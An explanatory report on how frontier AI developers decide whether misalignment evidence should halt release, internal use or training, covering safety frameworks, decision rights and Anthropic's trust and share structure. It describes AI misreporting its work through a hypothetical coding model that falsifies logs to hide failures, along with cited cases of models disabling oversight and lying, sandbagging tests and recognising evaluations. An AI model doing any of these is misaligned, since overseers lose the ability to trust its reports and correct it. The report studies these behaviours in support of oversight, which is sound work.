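# Who inside frontier AI developers decides whether evidence of misalignment should stop work

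## From a test result to a decision: the people and powers involved

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models and test them during training and before release. Some tests measure skill, and others examine conduct, such as whether a model deceives the people it works for or takes actions nobody authorised. Risk management remains largely voluntary, so the response to a troubling result depends mostly on each company's own arrangements for who reads the result, who judges how serious it is, who may stop work because of it, and who may reverse that decision.

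### Misalignment and dangerous capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a model as misaligned when it tends to act in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. The report describes an experiment that shows how misalignment can arise unintentionally. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and its training scores could not have revealed this because the coin was always there during training.

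Language models have shown more serious versions of the same gap. In laboratory tests, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Results like these, and similar incidents in real use, are evidence of misalignment.

Capability evidence concerns what a model can do, whatever its aims. A model that explains to a novice how to make a biological weapon may be doing what the user asked. The danger comes from the user, and the developer can respond by training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts or restricting access. A misaligned model could cause harm without a malicious user, and restrictions on customers would do little to prevent it.

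Evidence of capability and evidence of misalignment each affect how the other should be read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a model to escape human control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The coin-seeking agent had a misdirected aim but no means of doing damage with it. Misalignment can also make capability evidence unreliable. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer that finds its model deceiving evaluators therefore has reason to doubt its other test results, including the reassuring ones.

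### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 twelve had done so, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to write, publish and follow one.

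Most of these policies work in a similar way. The company describes a threat, such as a novice producing a known pathogen with a model's help. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the threat becomes serious, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must stop unless it has certain safeguards in place.

This design suits capability evidence, since a test of skill yields a result that the company can compare with a threshold. Misalignment evidence is harder to compare in this way. If a model deceives its evaluators once in a hundred runs, for example, it is not obvious what threshold that crosses. In METR's list of the threats that each of the twelve policies covered, only Google DeepMind's entry named misalignment, though Naver's and xAI's listed loss of control. Coverage has since widened, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling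 Policy* (2026) now has a category for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

### One finding, followed upward

In a hypothetical case, a company is preparing to release a model that writes software. Its evaluators give the model the same repair job 500 times in a sealed test environment. In nine runs, the repair fails and the model, without being instructed to, edits the log file to make the failure look like a success. It then reports that the job is done.

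The evaluators have the power to choose the tests, read the records of each run and judge what the results mean. Nine runs in 500 might come from a fault in the test environment, or from a scoring rule that rewarded clean logs during training, so that the model learned to produce them by any means. Or they might reflect a broader tendency to hide failure, which would show up in very different tasks. The evaluators can investigate by changing the scoring, repeating the runs and trying other kinds of work. Their judgment matters more than their low rank suggests, because if they attribute the nine runs to a software fault, nobody above them is likely to hear about them.

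If they take the finding seriously and write it up, the report goes to an advisory body, which in this company is a group of senior safety and research staff. The group might recommend more tests, a release with an added monitor that catches log edits, or a delay until the company has retrained the model. Its recommendation may be very influential, but the person who receives it can still reject it.

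A model goes no further unless the decision-maker approves it. By approving, the decision-maker accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make this judgement together. In most cases they inform the board, and a separate trust that elects some of its members, only after deciding.

An oversight body, usually the board of directors or one of its committees, sits above the decision-maker. It may have the power to overrule, either by reversing a particular decision or by ordering a different course. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal group advises the chief executive or a delegate, who may decide with or without the group's participation, and the board may reverse the decision.

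The power to appoint or dismiss people affects decisions only indirectly. A board that cannot reverse a release may still be able to replace the chief executive who approved it. Similarly, whoever picks the members of the company's advisory body and decides whether to renew their terms has some influence over its recommendations before there is any finding to consider.

Different people can hold these powers. Suppose the company's trustees can replace most of the board and the board can dismiss the chief executive, but neither has a right to see test results. The chief executive approves the release, and the nine runs appear in a technical annex that stays inside the research division. The trustees have the most drastic power in the company but no reason to use it, because they don't know there is anything to object to. The evaluators, who know all about the runs, have no power to stop anything.

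Even trustees who learned of the nine runs would find it hard to intervene, because dismissal is better suited to a pattern of bad decisions than to a single urgent one. They would have to remove directors, who would then have to remove an executive, over one disputed judgement about a 2% failure rate. The release could go ahead in the meantime, and a new chief executive might make the same choice.

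European rules divide the work somewhat differently. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI") can sign in connection with their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes an arrangement that it presumes to be adequate. Executives who run research or product development manage the risk. A different executive, who must not run either, monitors the process and conducts risk assessments. A board committee or an independent body oversees the whole process, and an audit function checks that it is sound. The separation is meant to prevent the person responsible for releasing a product from also assessing its safety. The Code also requires companies to give these people resources, including staff, money, computing power and access to information.

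However, none of these four roles carries an express right to stop a release. A company could fill all four and still leave the power to approve entirely with its chief executive. A company can also have some parts of risk governance in place and lack others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies separately on whether each major risk has a named owner, whether managers have a standing risk committee, and whether there are rules for deciding to proceed or stop. One company received 90% for its committee, 75% for its rules and 0% for risk owners, because its framework did not mention any.

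### Formal and real authority

Someone may hold a power on paper but have little effect on what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and attributes the gap between them to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and their aims are reasonably close, she will usually approve what he proposes, because her own choice might well be worse. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision.

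Their model has two people, a principal with formal authority and an agent who looks for projects. With probability *E* the principal learns what the projects are worth, and she then picks her own favourite, which brings her a profit *B*. With probability 1 − *E* she learns nothing. The agent, for his part, learns the facts with probability *e*. If he is informed and she is not, he proposes the project he likes best and she accepts it. On average that project brings her only a fraction α of *B*, so α measures how far his choice serves her interests. Learning costs her effort, written *g*(*E*). Her expected payoff is:

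*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*)

The first term covers the cases she really decides, and the second covers the cases he really decides. Suppose a board informs itself about one decision in five (*E* = 0.2), while the staff below it know the facts nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). The board then controls 20% of decisions and the staff control 72%, even though the board has full formal authority over every decision. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to propose anything.

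The principal also chooses how hard to look. In the model, she investigates until the benefit of a little more effort, (1 − α*e*)·*B*, equals the burden of making it. That benefit shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or his aims move closer to hers, so a board with capable staff it trusts will sensibly check less, which saves effort as long as the staff deserve that trust.

Control also moves down to subordinates when a superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent. A superior with many matters to supervise learns less about each. To study urgency, Aghion and Tirole considered a product with a limited life on the market, where every day of checking is a day of lost profit. They found that the shorter the product's life, the more cursory the check. A chief executive who receives the log-editing report two days before a launch is in a similar position. Adding overseers may not help,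 because when several principals share the benefit of good supervision, each may leave the work to the others, and the group can end up less informed than a single superior would have been.

In the model, a superior defers to a subordinate whose aims she thinks are close to her own, so expertise alone does not give the safety staff control. If the chief executive believes that the advisory body would use any pretext to delay a launch, its expertise will count for less, and a product team with its own account of the nine runs may have the real authority. Subordinates whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may also tell her less when she has the formal authority, because they fear what she will do with the information. For example, a team that badly wants to ship has a motive to describe nine falsified logs as a minor reliability issue.

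The theory suggests that counting how often a decision-maker has overruled an advisory body can be a misleading way to judge a company. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that such counts need correcting for self-censorship, because people do not make proposals they expect to be rejected. An advisory body that expects the chief executive to reject a delay may never recommend one, and its record will then show unbroken agreement with the chief executive. A body so respected that the chief executive always follows its advice would have the same record.

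### Release, internal deployment and training

"Stopping work" can mean halting a model's release to customers, its internal deployment, or its further training. Internal deployment is the use of the model by the company's own staff and systems, often well before any public release. Deciding to halt one of these does not imply halting the others.

In the invented case, delaying the release would protect customers from falsified logs. But if the company's engineers already use the model to write and test their own code, it may be hiding failures in real work now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the danger of a deployment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can access and what it has permission to do. An internal coding agent may rank higher on all three than a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by a misaligned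 model to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

Halting training can also keep an unwanted behavior from getting stronger while the developer finds and changes the scoring rule that rewards it. If a rule has been rewarding clean logs, each further round of training under it may strengthen the model's tendency to produce them, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses the model.

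The halts also differ in what happens if nobody acts. A release normally waits for someone's approval, so a decision-maker with doubts can block it by not signing off, and one who is slow or uninformed tends to delay it. Internal use and training may already be under way when the finding arrives, in which case they continue until someone with the authority to stop them does so.

Written policies treat deployment, development and internal use differently. In METR's count from December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment plans, eight contained conditions for halting development, and six contained both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development. METR's list of common elements had no separate entry for halting internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet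 Californian and European law, mentions internal use separately. Under it, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may receive approval for continued development and internal use, and the company may also deploy it.

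## When misalignment evidence counts as decisive

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe how they judge a model's remaining risk, but none gives a figure for how much risk from misalignment is acceptable. Someone ruling on the nine falsified logs could read all three policies and still not know whether to halt the release.

Capability findings leave less room for doubt once the company has accepted them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified the first model to reach that level, after extra tests to confirm an earlier suspicion.

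Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it has no comparable rule because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks for arguments instead of test scores. It accepts that this creates a problem, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

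The share of runs in which a model misbehaves would not work as a threshold for stopping work. A model that fakes a log in 2% of runs may do no lasting harm, while one that would sabotage safety research on a single well-chosen occasion might pass every test. Much also depends on how people use the model. In its sabotage risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It contrasted this with models that routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight. Falsified logs would be more worrying in that second case because people would be less likely to catch them.

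Companies publish risk judgments in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of catastrophic misaligned action to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reported that the company's rating had since risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's policy does not require a halt at either rating, so the change alone did not oblige anyone to stop work.

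### What the three standards measure

Anthropic's category for misalignment concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. If such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe, the developer should make a "strong argument" that it will not do so.

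Where the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, Anthropic expects that a fairly simple argument from the model's limited capabilities may be enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably have to combine several kinds of support, including code review and restricted access, monitoring, tests showing that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Only the propensity evidence concerns what the model tends to do, rather than what its abilities and access would allow. The nine falsified logs would weaken that part of the argument but might not affect the rest, since the developer could reply that its evaluators caught the model easily. Anthropic does not specify how much an argument can be weakened before it no longer counts as strong.

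In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade many detection methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. A Tier 3 model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

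The tiers almost entirely describe skill. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", which leaves open whether it would do so unprompted. The log-editing model acted without instruction, which is a bad sign about its tendencies, but the evaluators caught it, which suggests it is not very good at evasion. It would therefore probably rank low on the tiers, however troubling its conduct was.

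OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses tendencies more clearly, defining "undermining safeguards" by both ability and propensity. The response it lists applies only to models with High or Critical capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. If evaluators find that such a model tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are adequate despite that tendency. The finding makes this harder to show, but does not by itself stop anything.

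Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The level is easy to trigger in one respect, because nobody has to show that the model would undermine human control. But the doubt has to arise from the model's abilities, so a model that is weak in these abilities but has a strong tendency to deceive could stay below the level. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google deems it acceptable under the framework for further development and deployment. Google's other safety practices would then have to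 deal with the deception.

Google considers a model's propensities once the model has reached the stealth level. It can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, given what is known about those propensities, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. Google says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Besides testing for the stealth level, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment, which covers cheating and overreach, and a "holistic" assessment of loss-of-control risks.

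### Proceed unless shown dangerous, or stop unless shown safe

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. A company may proceed unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or stop unless someone shows that it is safe. If the evaluators spend two weeks on the nine falsified logs and still cannot tell what caused them, the release goes ahead under the first rule and waits under the second.

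Anthropic's "strong argument" standard puts the burden on the developer, so on its own it implies that work stops by default. However, the standard is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's firm promises to delay work are narrower and concern models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety measures. In other circumstances it "would strongly consider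 pausing". Its periodic Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, so it could decide to proceed without a strong argument.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leans towards stopping as well. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what could undermine that reasoning. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. But it makes that decision through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Because most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory, there is no settled point at which doubts about a model's tendencies must count against it.

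OpenAI has since adopted a firmer default for some internal work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, would stay on hold until there was more evidence of alignment. The company has also changed how it monitors training and testing. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt about whether an alert is false is therefore enough to halt work already under way, but the rule does not cover releases. OpenAI plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring these safeguards together.

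At Google, whether work continues by default depends on the model's abilities and the activity. Work proceeds while a model is below the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Once a model reaches that level, external deployment and high-risk internal deployment must wait until the appropriate governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google can continue developing the model without that finding, but it must still judge the model's security to be adequate.

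### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real model. Before the nine falsified logs come to light, a company's head of safety and its head of product agree that there is a 0.2% chance that the model is dangerously misaligned. They also agree that such a finding is five times likelier if the model is dangerously misaligned than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that factor:

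(0.002 / 0.998) × 5 ≈ 0.010

The finding raises the probability that the model is dangerously misaligned nearly fivefold, but only to about 1% (odds of 0.010).

Whether 1% justifies a halt depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability of dangerous misalignment, *H* the harm if the company goes ahead with a dangerous model, and *C* the cost of delay. Going ahead carries an expected harm of *p* × *H*, while halting costs *C* whether or not the model is dangerous. Halting is therefore the better choice when:

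*p* > *C* / *H*

Both officials put the harm from dangerous misalignment at 1,000, in the same units they use for losses from delay. The head of safety puts the loss from a delay at 5, which makes her threshold 0.5%, so she wants a halt. The head of product puts it at 20, perhaps because customers would go elsewhere or because hospitals are waiting for the model. His threshold is 2%, so he would release it. The evidence is decisive only for her, even though they agree on what it shows. To change his mind, the finding would have to be about ten times likelier under dangerous misalignment than without it, whereas two and a half times would have been enough for her.

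Officials may also disagree about the probability they start from. With the same finding and the same harm, the results are:

| Probability before the finding | Probability after it | Halt if delay costs 5? | Halt if delay costs 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25% | No | No |
| 0.2% | 1% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |

An official who starts with an estimate of 1% and rates the harm of delay at 5 should have stopped work before seeing the logs, because 1% is above the 0.5% threshold. That official needs evidence of safety to proceed, while one who starts at 0.2% needs evidence of danger to stop. People may therefore prefer one default over the other because of an estimate they made before any test.

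The factor of five depends on the evaluators' diagnosis. If they trace the nine runs to a fault in the test environment that would have affected any model, the finding is equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned, so the probability stays at 0.2% and neither official would halt the release.

The formula also assumes that a halt prevents all of the harm. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. If a halt would prevent only half of the harm, the head of safety's threshold doubles to 1%, which leaves her almost indifferent between halting and continuing. Anthropic's argument is weaker when the danger is sabotage by the company's own model inside its own systems, because a rival's progress would not make that model safer to use.

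### Safety cases as a standard of proof

Officials rarely have probabilities this precise. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a judgement as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a given use. Critics can then challenge each claim. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued, among other things, that its models had only a weak ability to deceive on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals.

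By August 2026 the argument had grown to eight main claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If they did, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it would mitigate catastrophic harm. The case therefore depends heavily on the first judgement, and readers may interpret its wording differently. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, again for illustration, someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1% is left with a 0.4% chance of unmitigated misalignment, and someone who reads it as 10% is left with 4%. Both officials in the example above would go ahead at 0.4% and halt at 4%.

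A company can accept the burden of showing that its model is safe and still accept a weak argument that it is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on AI Lab Watch, describes the 2025 version as clearly better than its predecessor, but objects that its sections on safeguards do not commit OpenAI to any particular level of confidence that the safeguards will work.

Google requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level, such as being able to fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Google's earlier, exploratory approach used critical levels to mark when a model starts to think deceptively (Google DeepMind, 2025). Stealth and Situational Awareness is now a tracked level, a lower grade introduced in 2026 for significant but less than severe risks. Google periodically assesses risks at this level, so it can deploy a model with worrying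 stealth abilities on a less formal argument than a safety case.

### When the model may recognise the test

A test result that shows no misalignment is hard to interpret if the model can tell a test from real work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test gets the same result as one that behaves well everywhere.

In the illustrative example, the probability of dangerous misalignment is 1% after the nine logs. The evaluators then devise a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerously misaligned one passes only 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 0.1%, and the head of safety can lift her halt.

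Now suppose that a dangerously misaligned model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well when it did. It would pass in those cases and in a tenth of the others, or 82% of the time overall. A clean result then lowers the probability of dangerous misalignment only from 1% to about 0.8%, which is still above her threshold. With the other figures unchanged, the test can't change her decision if a misaligned model would recognise it more than about 45% of the time.

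Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's case begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could undermine the oversight it relies on. If that claim is right, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that none has occurred. Several later claims rely on that same absence, so they would all weaken if the first claim were wrong.

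A bad result can also become harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a scenario is artificial might treat misconduct in it as harmless. Evaluators would then have to find out whether it behaves the same way when it believes the consequences are real.

If a model sandbags, meaning that it performs differently in evaluations than it would in real conditions, OpenAI requires evaluators either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true performance. This works reasonably well for capability, because evaluators can add a margin to a score, but it is much less helpful for conduct. The most cautious assumption about a model that has shown no misconduct is that it is misaligned and hiding it, and under that assumption no behavioural test could clear the model.

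*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, presents tests of whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and reason its way around oversight. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be capable of successful scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's. The model's inclinations then matter much less, so the developer doesn't have to rely on its good conduct. The researchers made this case for what were then the latest Gemini models. A model could in principle fail on purpose, but to do so convincingly it would need some of the awareness and stealth that the tests measure.

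A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm only until models can pass the tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer must then rely more on safeguards and on evidence about the model's tendencies, which a more capable model is better able to distort. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as AI systems take over much of the research behind risk assessments. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage, including a thorough analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

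A company that proceeds by default will deploy a model that passed its alignment tests, even if the model may have recognised them as tests, but a company that stops by default needs evidence that holds even if the model can recognise tests. Records of the model's behaviour on real tasks could help, but to collect them the company must first allow some internal deployment, perhaps with narrow permissions and close monitoring.

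## Anthropic: the chief executive and a safety officer decide together

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make the final decision on whether a model's development, internal use or release goes ahead. The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. These rules come from version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026.

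### From draft to approval

The decision is based on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the risks its models pose and explain its reasons for proceeding. Under Anthropic's own procedure, staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. The company then invites internal criticism of weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

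The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it should go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Sending the comments with the report lets dissenting staff reach the board. Suppose the nine falsified logs had come from an Anthropic model, and one evaluator thought the draft understated their significance. The chief executive and the RSO could approve the report anyway, and the policy does not require them to answer the objection. The board and the trustees would receive the objection, but only after the approval.

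Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than those it has analysed before. The policy does not require it to suspend internal use in the meantime. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

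Much of the published reasoning about internal use can therefore appear after that use has begun. Two other checks come earlier. The RSO must also approve individual development and deployment decisions, and the August 2026 report describes a review before internal deployment.

### When the argument depends on rivals

The chief executive and the RSO cannot approve a Risk Report by themselves when Anthropic argues that the risk from AI is high but that its own models add little to it, because other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. For example, rivals' models might create a 5% chance of catastrophe whatever Anthropic does, and its new model might raise the chance to 5.1%. Anthropic could defend the extra 0.1 percentage points as small, even though the total is alarming.

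If such reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees could therefore withhold approval even if the board, the chief executive and the RSO all wanted to proceed.

The policy does not specify who judges whether the reasoning about rivals plays a major role. The RSO decides how to interpret the policy, so the judgement probably falls to the RSO, one of the two people whose authority the exception limits. Elsewhere in the policy, a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted, which can trigger an outside review, if the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT judges that it is. The LTBT's trustees have no equivalent right to declare that an argument depends on rivals. They could protest once they received the report, but by then the chief executive and the RSO would have approved it.

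The threshold for involving the trustees is also fairly high. Anthropic must publish extra material, including a comparison with its competitors, whenever it finds the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk analysis. Partial reliance doesn't by itself bring in the trustees, so a report could discuss rivals at some length and still need only two approvals. An argument that the absolute risk is low doesn't require any comparison with rivals. Anthropic made this kind of argument in August 2026 when it rated misalignment risk "low", so the people who settle the rating also influence whether the trustees get a vote.

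### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Besides approving development and deployment decisions, the RSO proposes changes to the policy and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the work has enough resources. The RSO also interprets the policy's wording, checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it, and handles reports of violations. One person may therefore interpret a rule, approve a release under it and then hear a complaint that the release broke it. Staff can take such a complaint to another executive instead. If it concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

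The first two people to hold the post were co-founders of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish held it for about a year after the policy began in 2023, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. A co-founder has the standing to disagree with the chief executive and is hard to ignore. But he also shares responsibility for the company's strategy, and a chief science officer has a stake in the research whose risks he must judge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people whose aims are close have less reason to check each other's work. Requiring approval from two co-founders may therefore provide less of a check than it appears to.

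Version 3.4 has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO, such as when the RSO reads about the nine falsified logs and wants to delay the release but the chief executive wants to go ahead. The policy assigns the determination to both of them, so the most natural reading is that the release needs both to agree, which would give the RSO a veto. An RSO could adopt that reading under the power to interpret the policy.

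The chief executive may nevertheless be able to break a deadlock by replacing the RSO. The policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" and promises to maintain the position, but it does not specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who may end the appointment. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in a corporation the board usually selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage the employees. If that applies to the RSO, the chief executive could appoint someone else. The board would probably notice, but the policy does not require its consent.

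A deadlock would also be less likely to stop work already under way. If both officials approved an internal coding agent in June and the RSO changes her mind in August, the policy does not make clear whether the June approval lapses or stands until both withdraw it.

### The trustees and the directors they elect

The LTBT's main power is over who sits on the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the company's final prospectus, reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. It can also remove the directors it elects.

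The existing trustees, not the shareholders or the chief executive, appoint new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust has five places, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

Anthropic's trustees are better informed than those of the hypothetical company in the first section, who could replace directors but had no right to see test results. Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, Anthropic has had a formal duty to brief its trustees regularly on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. In that version, Anthropic also gave them the power to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and to approve or reject the company's choice of external reviewers.

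A trustee worried by the nine falsified logs could therefore ask for independent experts to examine the company's explanation. Anthropic would ask the reviewers to comment within 30 days. However, the request would not suspend the release or internal use that prompted it, so their comments might arrive after customers had the model.

The trustees could force a halt only through the directors. The policy gives the board no express right to reverse an approval by the chief executive and the RSO, but a board can normally instruct a chief executive and replace one who does not comply. The four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three, but only if all four agreed with the trustees that work should stop, because the trustees do not control how the directors they elect vote. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board.

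The trustees have less influence over the rules themselves. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. In principle, the board could narrow or remove the trustees' veto over arguments that depend on rivals, even if the trustees objected. The trustees' protection is their power to replace the directors who voted for the change.

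### What the November 2026 share offering changed

Anthropic completed its first sale of shares to the public on 20 November 2026, when, as Anthropic (2026) announced, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The sale could have given outside investors a say in the company's leadership, but the founders arranged the voting rights to prevent that. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, of which only one was for sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, and Zinner's account of the final one set out who holds each class and what votes it carries:

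| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
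| T | The LTBT | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote. The founders' single Class F share carries a majority of that vote, so they can fill all three seats on their own. The offering therefore gave the founders more power and left the trust's board majority in place. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but neither company's shares carry a vote on general matters.

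This arrangement protects the chief executive from investors. Shareholders cannot vote out the directors who supported his decision, whether they are angry about a delayed release or think a release was dangerous. The trust is the only outside check that has votes. A co-founder who serves as RSO belongs to the same voting company as the chief executive, so the two people who approve Risk Reports may also share control of three board seats.

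Critics doubt that the trust could win a serious conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the prospectus, objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use to end the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay.

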